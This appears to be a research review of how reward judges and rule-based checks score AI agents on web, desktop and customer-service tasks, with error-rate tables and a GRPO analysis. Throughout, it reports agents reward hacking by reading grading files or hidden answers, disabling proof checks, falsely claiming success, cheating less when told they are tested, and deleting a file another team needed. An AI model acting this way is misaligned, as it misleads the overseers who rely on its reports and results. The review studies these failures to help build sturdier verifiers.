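The judge that Yang and colleagues used to train their web agent in 2026 reads more than any of these: the request, the final answer, recent screenshots, the agent's actions and a short text message after each action. Software writes these messages by comparing the page before and after the action. They might report that a new page opened or that scrolling failed. Because the agent can't write them, they help the judge check the agent's closing claim. A typical training run needed about 43,200 verdicts from GPT-4.1, which cost around 545 US dollars, so Yang and colleagues trained a smaller judge to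 imitate those verdicts. Later verifiers also gather new evidence instead of only reading a record of the run.

### Which agents learn from which reward

Yang and colleagues compare the training methods of 13 web and computer-use agents. Eight of these practised in an interactive environment:

| System | Where the agent practised | What decided success |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRL | Simulated websites | Rules |
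| RAGEN | Simulated websites | Rules |
| WebAgent-R1 | Researchers' copies of websites | Rules |
| WebRL | Researchers' copies of websites | Trained judge |
| PAE | Live websites | Prompted judge |
| WebGym | Live websites | Prompted judge |
| OpenWebRL (Yang and colleagues) | Live websites | Prompted judge, or a trained one in a separate run |
| UI-TARS-2 | Computer-use sandbox | A mixture |

All three systems that trained on live websites used learned judges. Of the four that trained on simulated or copied sites, three used rules. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these rule-based systems, which received a success-or-failure reward for each run. This is the same kind of outcome reward as the answer check in maths.

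Unlike the others, WebRL ran on copied websites, where rule-based checks were possible. It still used a learned judge because it generates new tasks during training from the ones the agent has just failed, and nobody has written checks for those. *Weblica* (2026) also offers reproducible training environments, but it uses GPT-4o as the judge because many of its tasks are too open-ended for a program to check. So to avoid a learned outcome reward, someone has to be able to write a check for each task, even when the website is controlled.

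This limits the argument from maths to the web. Its fourth step, that many outcomes need a learned reward, holds for most training on the live web and for tasks that a system makes up as it goes. It doesn't apply to an airline agent whose developers can compare databases, or to a desktop agent whose saved files a script can read. For those agents, the outcome reward can still be a rule, and the case for preferring it over a learned step reward is much the same as in maths. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, counts checkability as an advantage of such tasks over ordinary text generation. A changed address or database record is fairly objective evidence, according to the survey, but incomplete when the goal is ambiguous or depends on the user's preferences.

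Developers can therefore avoid relying on a learned judge by keeping to tasks that rules can check, but then the agent practises on only a few websites, because modern sites are hard to copy in full. *WebArena* reproduces four kinds of site, plus a few tools and reference works. To train on anything like the 127,645 websites in Bai and colleagues' collection, developers currently need a learned judge.

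## How often do learned judges pass failed runs?

On recorded web runs, learned judges from 2025 passed 12% to 27% of failed runs. On customer-service runs, a judge built on a small general-purpose model passed more than 90% of failed runs. None of the agents had trained against the judge that scored them, so nothing had pushed their failures to look like successes.

### Twelve judges on the same web runs

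In the broadest test, Lù and colleagues ran four agents, built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, on 351 tasks from five benchmarks. WebArena and VisualWebArena use copied sites, and AssistantBench uses the live web. WorkArena has basic tasks in ServiceNow, a platform for office work such as IT requests, and WorkArena++ combines such tasks into longer ones. Six web-agent researchers judged whether each of the resulting 1,302 runs had succeeded.

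Lù and colleagues then compared 12 judges with the experts on the 1,106 runs set aside for testing. Three judges followed earlier designs, including two versions of Pan and colleagues' judge. The other nine were general models that received the final page and the agent's actions and reasoning. The table shows a selection of the results. The paper doesn't report the false positive rates, but they can be calculated from its other figures.

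| Scorer | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 83.8% | 55.9% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, final page as text | 69.8% | 83.1% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 12% |
| Pan and colleagues' design, final screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, final page as text | 64.3% | 89.8% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini, final page as text | 61.5% | 86.1% | 20% |
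| NNetNav, summaries of page changes | 52.5% | 82.4% | 27% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures. The paper misreads this when it concludes that judges wrongly mark 30% of runs as successful. The GPT-4o judge passed 351 runs, of which 106 were failures. Those 106 are 30% of the passed runs, but only 10% of all runs and 13% of the failed ones. The 30% is still a serious problem in training, because it is the share of rewarded runs that failed.

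Overall precision also doesn't show which benchmarks the judge did badly on. The next table breaks down the GPT-4o judge's results by benchmark, again calculated from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | True successes | Failed runs passed | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 119 of 310 | 45 of 191 | 24% | 70.2% |
| VisualWebArena | 79 of 276 | 40 of 197 | 20% | 63.0% |
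| WorkArena | 37 of 64 | 2 of 27 | 7% | 94.6% |
| WorkArena++ | 52 of 348 | 17 of 296 | 6% | 63.0% |
| AssistantBench | 8 of 108 | 2 of 100 | 2% | 77.8% |

The judge passed about the same share of failed runs on WorkArena and WorkArena++. Its precision was much higher on WorkArena, mostly because the agents succeeded in 58% of runs there and only 15% on WorkArena++. On the copied shops and forums, the judge passed a larger share of failed runs, at least a fifth.

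The rule-based checks, by contrast, passed few failures but rejected 44% of the true successes. For example, when a user asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine, the check rejects a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it accepts only the park's name. On VisualWebArena, the GPT-4o agent's success rate was 35.9% according to the experts, 17.4% according to the rules, and 47.8% according to the GPT-4o judge. On WebArena, the rules also ranked the Qwen agent above the GPT-4o agent, reversing the experts' order.

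### How the judges go wrong

Lù and colleagues describe four common kinds of error their GPT-4o judge made, but they don't count how often each occurred. An agent in training could exploit some of them more easily than others.

| Error | Example | What an agent could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts a wrong description of the page | The agent opens an item in the first row and writes that it is the one in the second row | To describe whatever page it reaches as the right one |
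| The judge accepts a false claim of success | The agent fails several times to apply a search filter, then writes that it has applied it | To claim success after a failure |
| The judge misses part of the instruction | The agent leaves the cereal in the cart | To stop before a step that the judge overlooks |
| The judge misreads an action | The agent finds a travel time but reports the task as impossible instead of answering | Little, since answering would have been just as easy |

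The first two errors look the most dangerous. Writing a false sentence takes an agent almost no effort, and the same sentence can work on many tasks. Stopping early works only where the judge tends to overlook the missing step, but "buy" instructions are common enough to make stopping early worth learning. The last error would become more serious if the judge also accepted agents' reports that a task was impossible when they had barely tried it.

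An experiment by Lù and colleagues suggests that the GPT-4o mini judge relies heavily on the agent's own account and could reach most of its verdicts without seeing the page. They removed the screenshot and text of the final page, leaving the page addresses, the actions and the agent's reasoning. Precision was 60.7%, compared with 61.5% to 64.5% when the judge had some view of the page. Recall fell further, to 73.9% from at least 78.3%.

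*OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark covering several kinds of agent task, found a similar problem. A second model reviewed suspicious passes against the record of each run and rejected 143 of them as unsupported. The largest group came from runs stuck in loops. In other cases, the judge gave credit for "pseudo-tool-calls", mistaking plausible text for work the agent had carried out. These 143 cases are less certain than the experts' labels because the reviewer was a language model.

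There is also evidence that an agent's message isn't always persuasive. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) randomly varied whether three judges of software fixes received the agent's closing message along with its code. On failed fixes, the message changed the pass rate by between −1.5 and +0.6 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. But these judges received the whole code change, whereas a web judge often has only part of the evidence. The agents had also never been rewarded for persuading a judge, so their messages are a weak test of how persuasive training could make them.

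Judges are even worse at detecting unwanted side effects. When the GPT-4o judge flagged a run for risky side effects, the experts agreed only 7.7% of the time, and the best rate for any judge was 14.1%. A developer who used these judges to penalise an agent for ordering ten other things along with the cereal would mostly penalise harmless runs.

### Consistent verdicts on forbidden actions

A customer service agent can fail by doing what the customer asks. One customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation, which the airline's policy doesn't allow. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the judge passes the run.

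This example comes from *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), which studies the airline and shop tasks in τ²-bench. Two agents, built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, each attempted 90 tasks three times under each of four arrangements of extra safety checks, for a total of 2,160 runs. A GPT-4.1 mini judge read each conversation with its tool calls and gave two separate verdicts. Im compared these verdicts with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks the final database and the required actions against a stored answer.

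The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that native scoring failed, or 92.3%. It passed about 96% of all runs, so its two verdicts could match on 98.2% of runs even though it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2%. Native scoring passed 53.4% of runs, so a judge that passed every run without reading it would have agreed with native scoring almost as often, and with itself every time.

Consistency shows only that a judge's errors aren't random. A developer can reduce random errors by asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote, but voting won't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. A consistent mistake is also easier for an agent to learn during training, because the same behaviour earns the reward each time.

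Native scoring can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled by hand whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 120 of the runs, without seeing any automatic verdict. Weighted to represent all 2,160 runs, their labels matched native scoring 81.8% of the time and the judge 58.4%. Im reports the judge's "false pass" rate as 39.9% of all runs. The two labellers marked about 43% of runs as failures, so the judge passed roughly 92% of the failures, much the same as before.

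In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. Im also tried stronger judges on the 120 runs, with and without the company's policy document. The table shows the results when every judge received the full conversation.

| Scorer | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
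| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Minimal rule | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |

When given the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change, but only by failing most of the correct runs too. Using it as a reward would leave many groups of runs with no passes, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups.

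The minimal rule checks whether the task calls for a change to the database and whether one happened. Its perfect score was guaranteed, because Im counted a run among the 11 only if the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for, which is what the rule tests. The rule also needs someone to specify in advance whether each task calls for a change, which the judges weren't told. And it can't assess the change itself, so it passed all 25 runs in which the agent was right to make a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

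Eleven runs is also a very small sample. If a judge passes 10 of 11, a standard 95% confidence interval for its underlying pass rate is about 59% to nearly 100%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which passed 6 of 11, the interval is 23% to 83%. These intervals may be too narrow, because they assume independent runs and some of the 11 may share a task. The sample is enough to show that the GPT-4.1 judges don't reliably catch forbidden changes, but not to rank judges that differ by one or two passes. The 929 passes out of 1,007 are stronger evidence that the GPT-4.1 mini judge is lenient.

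A judge in commercial use had a similar weakness. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's built-in judge found well under a quarter of the quality problems that people confirmed by reading the conversations. Many such problems are less serious than a failed order, so the share it missed isn't a false positive rate for whole runs.

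### How far people agree about success

These error rates treat human labels as the truth, but people disagree too. Lù and colleagues had a second expert label the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs, and the two experts agreed on 89.3% of them. Li counts 84 runs with two labels in the test data, so the experts disagreed on nine. Some tasks are ambiguous enough to allow this. If a user asks for the cheapest cereal and two boxes have the same lowest price, one expert may accept either and another may expect the agent to mention the tie.

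A judge that matched one expert perfectly would also reproduce that expert's decisions on disputed cases. Past about 90% agreement, it is therefore hard to tell whether a judge is getting closer to true success or to one person's reading of it. The GPT-4o judge agreed with the experts on 81% of WebArena runs, which is closer to the human figure than its 70% precision might suggest. On live-site tasks, Xue and colleagues report that WebJudge agrees with people around 85% of the time. But disputed cases are unlikely to explain all of the GPT-4o judge's errors, because on WebArena it passed 45 failed runs and rejected only 13 successful ones.

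In 84% of runs, Im's two labellers agreed on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, but they agreed on whether it had followed the policy in only 65%. After they met to settle the criteria and labelled the runs again, agreement about the policy rose to 74%.

Agreement is much better on narrower questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWORLD-PRO*, divided desktop tasks into subgoals and had people label every step. Two people judging whether a step completed its subgoal agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94. A GPT-5.6 Sol judge was right about subgoal completion 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second person. The judge was much worse than people at deciding whether a subgoal was possible.

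*APEX-Agents* (2026) also reports high accuracy on narrow questions. Its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, checks one requirement at a time, using the agent's output and a log of what the agent changed. It reached 96.7% precision and 98.1% recall on single requirements. Tasks have about four requirements on average, so errors can add up over a whole run. Still, the results show that language-model judges don't always have the low precision found on web runs.

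### Judges of 2026

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer judges, including GPT-5.6 and a Claude Opus model, on 292 of the web runs that Lù and colleagues had collected. The general-purpose models reached 77% to 89% precision, whereas no judge exceeded 70% in 2025. This implies that they passed between about 2% and 9% of the failures. But they recognised only 35% to 65% of the true successes, compared with more than 70% for every judge in the 2025 test. The newer judges worked without screenshots, which may explain some of the missed successes, because visual details such as a cartoon character on a cereal box are hard to confirm from text.

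Any judge can raise its precision by passing fewer runs, so it is fairer to compare how many true successes judges recognise at the same false positive rate. *SeekJudge* (2026) does this with a trained judge that scores each run, which lets developers choose the pass mark. At the false positive rate of CUAJudge, an earlier judge, it recognised 70% of true successes, compared with CUAJudge's 54%. At the rate of another earlier judge, World-State-Model, it recognised 80%, compared with 72% for World-State-Model. So some of the progress since 2025 comes from judges getting better at telling successes from failures.

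Tool-use runs remain harder to judge. *AgentJudgeBench* found that judges of all sizes levelled off at 77% to 82% accuracy on difficult requests without a reference answer. Li gave four recent judges 1,240 customer-service conversations from τ-bench. GPT-5 mini passed 57% of the failed conversations. GPT-6 Sol passed only 7% of them but rejected 79% of the successful ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 made each kind of error roughly a quarter of the time.

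GPT-6 Sol's strictness was partly reasonable, because the companies' policies tell the agent not to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. The older Claude agent in the test broke this rule in every conversation, and the GPT-4o agent broke it much less often. The database check doesn't test for this rule, but GPT-6 Sol cited it in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. On the shop tasks, GPT-4o scored 9 points below Claude on the database check but 17.8 points above Claude when GPT-6 Sol was the judge. Whether this reversal counts as an error depends on whether success requires following every rule or only getting the customer the right result.

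### Stronger agents' failures are harder to spot

A judge's false positive rate also varies with the agent. In Li's reanalysis of the web runs, the GPT-4o judge passed between 4.7% and 17.9% of failures, depending on the agent. Agents fail different tasks, and judges pass failures on some tasks more often than on others, so Li compared failures on the same tasks. In this comparison, all 14 learned judges in the published data and the rule-based checks passed the failures of the strongest agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more often than those of the other agents. They all passed the failures of the weakest agent, Llama 3.3, less often than those of the others.

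Four agents are too few to establish a pattern, so Li tested the idea on 35 coding agents working on 250 software problems, with automated tests deciding success. The three judges read the problem and the proposed fix but couldn't run it. Again, they passed more of the stronger agents' failures. On the same problems, the false positive rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the better half of the agents than for the rest. The pattern held in a second set of eight agents that used different software. A plausible explanation is that a strong agent's failed fix gets most things right, so the judge has fewer errors to notice.

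A judge's false positive rate may rise as training makes the agent stronger, even if the agent never learns to game the judge. Precision can still improve. Suppose an agent's true success rate rises from 20% to 50% while the judge's false positive rate doubles from 10% to 20%, and the judge recognises 90% of true successes throughout. Precision then rises from 69% to 82%, because more runs succeed and fewer fail. A developer who monitored only precision would think the judge was getting better, although each failure had become twice as likely to earn a reward.

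## Are rule-based checks of agent tasks any safer?

On the web runs collected by Lù and colleagues, rule-based checks wrongly passed only 4% of failed runs, compared with 12% to 27% for the learned judges. But those agents had not been trained to exploit the checks, and a check for an agent task is harder to get right than an answer key in maths. It has to describe the correct final state of a website or computer, and the agent may be able to change other things on that computer, including the files used for grading.

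### Successes scored as failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 public runs that rule-based checks had scored as failures. The sample was spread across agents, with 93 runs from Lù and colleagues' collection and 57 from *OSWorld*. Two language models reviewed every run with its screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 of those on which they agreed.

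The checks were wrong about 23 of the 150 runs (15.3%). In 16 of these, the agent had done the task, and in the other 7 the task was impossible or the environment was broken.

| Benchmark | Runs scored as failures | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
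| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. Agents on AssistantBench's live websites ran into search engine errors and tests meant to keep out bots. Zero errors in 24 WorkArena runs is encouraging, but the true error rate could still be above 10%.

These figures are shares of the runs that rules scored as failures. They can't be compared directly with the 44% in Lù and colleagues' test, which is the share of true successes that rules rejected. Most runs in that test failed, so the rejected successes made up only about 14% of the runs that the rules scored as failures.

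The 15.3% figure also depends on who reviews the runs. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, 7.7% of the verdicts were wrong according to Claude Sonnet's labels and 20.2% according to those of one human group. Without screenshots, both models detected far fewer of the successful runs that had been wrongly rejected.

Errors like these can't earn an agent extra reward, but they can still distort training. If the check passes one correct run and rejects another because of its wording, GRPO makes the rejected run less likely, and the agent learns the format the check accepts. A broken task does less harm, because every run scores zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so their results don't cover runs that the checks wrongly passed.

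### Credit for doing nothing

For *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied 17 widely used benchmarks, wrote a checklist for designing and assessing benchmarks, and applied it to ten of them. The checklist covers how developers report results and two kinds of validity. A benchmark has outcome validity if its checks pass every successful run and no failed ones. It has task validity if agents can solve a task exactly when they have the ability it is meant to test. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in outcome validity, and seven had flaws in task validity. The researchers favoured popular benchmarks, so these counts don't describe benchmarks in general.

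τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, provides the clearest case. In 38% of its airline tasks and 6% of its shop tasks, the customer asks for something the agent must refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The check passes the run if the database is unchanged at the end. An agent that sends empty replies therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, more than the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o that tried to do them.

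This could mislead training, especially for a weak agent. If the agent never solves the tasks that require a change, GRPO gets no learning signal from them. All of the signal would then come from the impossible tasks, where doing nothing earns full reward.

*WebArena* has a similar flaw in its impossible tasks, where the correct reply is "N/A". The language model that compares replies with the stored answer also accepts an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this and other flaws in answer matching inflate WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

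Several items on the checklist would improve the check for the cereal task. The check should accept every correct result, such as either box if two tie for cheapest. It should also cover anything that ought to stay the same, which would catch an agent that also ordered ten other items. The target state should be complex enough that an agent can't reach it by doing nothing or making a trivial change.

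### When agents game the checks

An agent that sends empty replies may just be a bad agent, but other agents look for ways around a check. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code or interfered with the task setup. When asked, the models correctly identified this as something users wouldn't want.

Three benchmarks from 2026 measure such behaviour. Their headline rates vary from 0% to 69%, mostly because the researchers chose tasks and runs very differently.

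*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on data processing, log analysis, program optimisation and file reconstruction. The agents could take shortcuts, such as reading grading files or inventing the output of a skipped step. Thaman set up the environment the way public benchmarks often do, with grading scripts and related files within the agent's reach, and did not plant the shortcuts as traps. Thaman used logs to detect shortcuts and counted any run that included one as an exploit, even if the final answer was correct.

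Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with rule-based rewards alone. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model, had a rate of 0.6%. This difference is consistent with the idea that reinforcement learning against rules encourages shortcuts, but the two models' training also differed in other ways. On harder versions of the tasks, where honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, the rate rose for all 13 models, including the two Claude models, which reached 1.8% and 1.2%.

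In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 runs (69%). They chose these runs from more than 31,000 public ones to study exploits, and some of the exploits came from agents that people had deliberately steered towards cheating. Two of the three sources, SkillsBench and ClawsBench, had 31,482 runs between them but supplied only 62 of the 314 runs with reward hacking. The collection is useful for studying how agents exploit checks, but not for estimating how often they do.

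*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) deliberately put the reference solution and tests for each of 89 command-line tasks in a folder that the agent could open, and used software to record any access to the files. Five agents attempted every task under five sets of instructions, for 2,225 runs in total. With no warning, the agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to read the folder reduced it to zero. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate was 47.7% with no warning, 59.8% with the general warning, and 16.3% with the instruction not to read the folder.

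These rates undercount exploits because the software can detect only the ones that Roth and colleagues planted. But they also overstate the risk in most real tasks, which don't come with the solution in a nearby folder. Opening a file isn't always deceptive. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so and offered to redo the work without them.

Roth and colleagues then ran four of the same models on two older benchmarks. On one, where agents could pass only by violating the specification, the models cheated in 78% to 100% of the tasks. On the other, called EvilGenie, they cheated in at most 2%. How often a model cheats can therefore depend heavily on the environment.

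These experiments mostly gave agents a command line or direct access to files. A browser-only agent usually can't open the files used to grade its purchases, so these rates don't transfer directly to web shopping. A web agent is more likely to benefit from an incomplete check, such as one that looks only for the right product code. The experiments also tested finished models, whereas an agent in training would receive extra reward each time an exploit worked.

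### Do the newest models cheat less?

News articles in December 2026 reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models rarely cheat, based on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan. Its reward hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest scores. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, whose results Gray Swan published in November 2026, scored 8.0%.

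Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than fooling a check. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

A low score on a cheating test may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in an environment designed to tempt agents into cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 also exploited a real flaw in the grading of a programming task. The researcher calls these results tentative because they come from only a couple of days' work. Still, they suggest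 that developers shouldn't leave a known flaw in a training reward just because the model scored well on a cheating test.

### Is a rule easier to repair than a judge?

If agents can game both rules and judges, rules might still be preferable because they are easier to repair. A rule is code, so a developer can find the condition that let a bad run pass, change it, and rescore the stored runs. A judge's verdict depends on billions of weights, so when it accepts an empty reply, there is no single weight the developer can correct.

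Zhu and colleagues' work on CVE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites, shows how well flawed checks can be repaired. One check looked for a certain command in a log without confirming that the command had run, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. Agents passed another check suspiciously often, which led the researchers to notice a shortcut in it. Scores fell when the researchers corrected both flaws and retested the agents.

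Judges can have faults that are much harder to anticipate. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reward model gave higher scores to replies that mentioned creatures such as goblins. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and so did other models that OpenAI then trained on those models' replies. Testers could measure this preference by comparing similar replies with and without goblins, but they would first have to think of goblins, and they couldn't remove the preference by deleting a line of code.

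Repairs to rule-based checks don't always reduce errors more than repairs to learned judges, however. Thaman restricted file access, protected the grader and verified each step, which cut the exploit rate by about 90%, from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant change in task success. Zhao and colleagues added empty openings to their maths judge's training data, which removed a similar share of its remaining errors on empty replies. But restricting file access gives the developer more certainty, because an agent with no access to the grading files can't read them by any method. The retrained judge rejected nearly all of the empty replies that Zhao and colleagues tried, but it might still pass other worthless replies. Huang and colleagues also found that retraining can change a judge's verdicts on inputs the developer never meant to affect.

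Rule-based checks can also have faults that are harder to fix. In one run that Zheng and colleagues studied, an agent had to submit a mathematical proof for a program to check. Its submission used a setting that switched off part of the checking, and the run earned full reward even though the grader ran in a separate environment. Banning that setting would stop this exploit, but not others that use the same file to influence the grader. Zheng and colleagues therefore argue for controlling everything that passes from the agent to the grader instead of patching one exploit at a time.

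They estimated the effect of such control by checking which recorded exploits each of six security measures would have made impossible. Running the grader in a separate environment was by far the most effective measure. For each of four types of exploit, it would have protected 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. The four types were reading hidden material, changing files that the grader relies on, passing it undeclared files, and supplying the score directly. None of the six would have helped when a grader treated a crash as a pass or when its criteria didn't capture what the task was meant to test.

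In one example of inadequate criteria, an agent had to match records belonging to the same customer. It found the hidden answers in a public repository and submitted results based on them. Another agent solved the same task honestly and received the same reward. Both final files were correct, so checking them can't reveal which agent used the hidden answers.

Someone has to examine how the agent got its result, and Zheng and colleagues use language models for part of this work, so repairing a rule can mean adding a learned judge. How well that judge works depends heavily on its evidence. A language model given only the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome was right about reward hacking 36% of the time. Zheng and colleagues' full system, which also had records made by the surrounding software, such as which files reached the grader, reached a verdict on 87.5% of 144 test runs and was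 right about 96% of those. Judges can do well with less evidence when the cheating is obvious. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model was highly effective at spotting clear cases in programming tasks, and that adding hidden tests helped very little.

Developers also have to find a rule's flaws before they can repair them, and automated searches still miss some. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts past exploits into eight recurring patterns and introduces BenchJack, which uses coding agents to search benchmarks for them. In a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, BenchJack identified every link in 23% to 94% of the known exploits, depending on the benchmark, and their own system did so in 77% to 100%. Both systems worked from the task files alone, before any agent had run. A developer can't inspect a judge's weights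 in the same way. But these tests cover exploits that were already known, and Thaman expects repairs to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler ones.

A repaired rule can break again when a live website changes. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. Keeping rules working is harder with more tasks because, although a fix to shared code can help every check that uses it, a fix to one shop's order check doesn't fix the next shop's. An improvement to a judge applies to every task it scores, which matters for a training set as large as Bai and colleagues'.

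## When does a judge's error become something an agent can exploit?

An agent can exploit a judge's errors only if something the agent does makes them more likely. If the judge is equally likely to be wrong whatever the agent does, its mistakes slow training down, but better behaviour still earns more reward.

### Errors that don't depend on behaviour

Suppose an agent has a strategy, a way of attempting a task, that truly succeeds with probability $p$. The judge passes a failed run with probability $a$ (its false positive rate) and rejects a true success with probability $b$ (its false negative rate). If a pass earns 1 and a rejection earns 0, the expected reward is

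$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for every strategy, the first term adds the same amount to each, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average. The factor $1-a-b$ shrinks the differences between strategies but preserves their order as long as $a + b$ is below 1. With $a = b = 0.2$, for example, strategies that succeed 30% and 50% of the time pass the judge 38% and 50% of the time, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. If $a + b$ equals 1, every strategy earns the same reward, and above 1 the order reverses.

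The factor equals recall minus the false positive rate, which statisticians call Youden's index, or $J$. The error rates from the web and customer-service tests give these values:

| Scorer | Recall | False positive rate | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge, web runs | 83% | 13% | 0.70 |
| NNetNav judge, web runs | 82% | 27% | 0.55 |
| Rule-based checks, web runs | 56% | 4% | 0.52 |
| GPT-6 Sol, customer service | 21% | 7% | 0.14 |
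| GPT-4.1 mini, customer service | about 99% | 92% | about 0.07 |

On this measure, the GPT-4o judge gives a stronger signal than the rule-based checks, which reject many correct runs. If errors didn't depend on the agent's behaviour, there would be no reason to prefer the rules.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (*Rate or Fate?*, 2026) analyzed how such errors affect GRPO. On average, a successful run's advantage exceeds a failed run's by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of $J$ therefore sets the direction of learning, and its size mainly affects the speed. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Python problems while randomly flipping the test verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

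| False positive rate | False negative rate | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

At the same $J$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. In theory, any run with a positive $J$ eventually reaches the accuracy of training on perfect verdicts, but 1,410 training steps were too few to test this. The theory also predicts a permanent loss of accuracy if training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, as many setups do.

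Other experiments found similar tolerance, with exceptions. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) sometimes reversed every test result in a group of runs. At rates up to 20%, this lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score by less than one percentage point on average, although the uncertainty was larger than that. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it, so at a 20% rate the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its size. Flipping the results of individual runs did more damage. Gupta and Joshi's (2026) review of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*, cites a Qwen model that still reached 72% on a maths benchmark with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

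### A strategy that only reports success

In all of these experiments, the model could do nothing to make an error more likely. Suppose instead that a web agent has two strategies. The first is to attempt the task honestly, with $p = 0.3$, $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.2$, so the judge passes it in $0.05 + 0.75 \times 0.3 = 27.5\%$ of runs. The second is to open a page or two and report that the task is done. This never succeeds, but the judge passes it in 45% of runs, so training reinforces false reports over honest attempts.

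A false report earns more reward than an honest attempt if the judge accepts such reports more than 27.5% of the time. If the judge keeps accepting 45% of false reports, the honest strategy must succeed more than 53% of the time to earn more than false reporting.

The advantages in GRPO show how this happens even though the judge usually recognises real success. If half the runs in a large group use each strategy, the average reward is about 0.36, and the expected advantages are:

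| Kind of run | Expected advantage |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt that succeeds | +0.91 |
| Honest attempt that fails | −0.65 |
| All honest attempts | −0.18 |
| False report | +0.18 |

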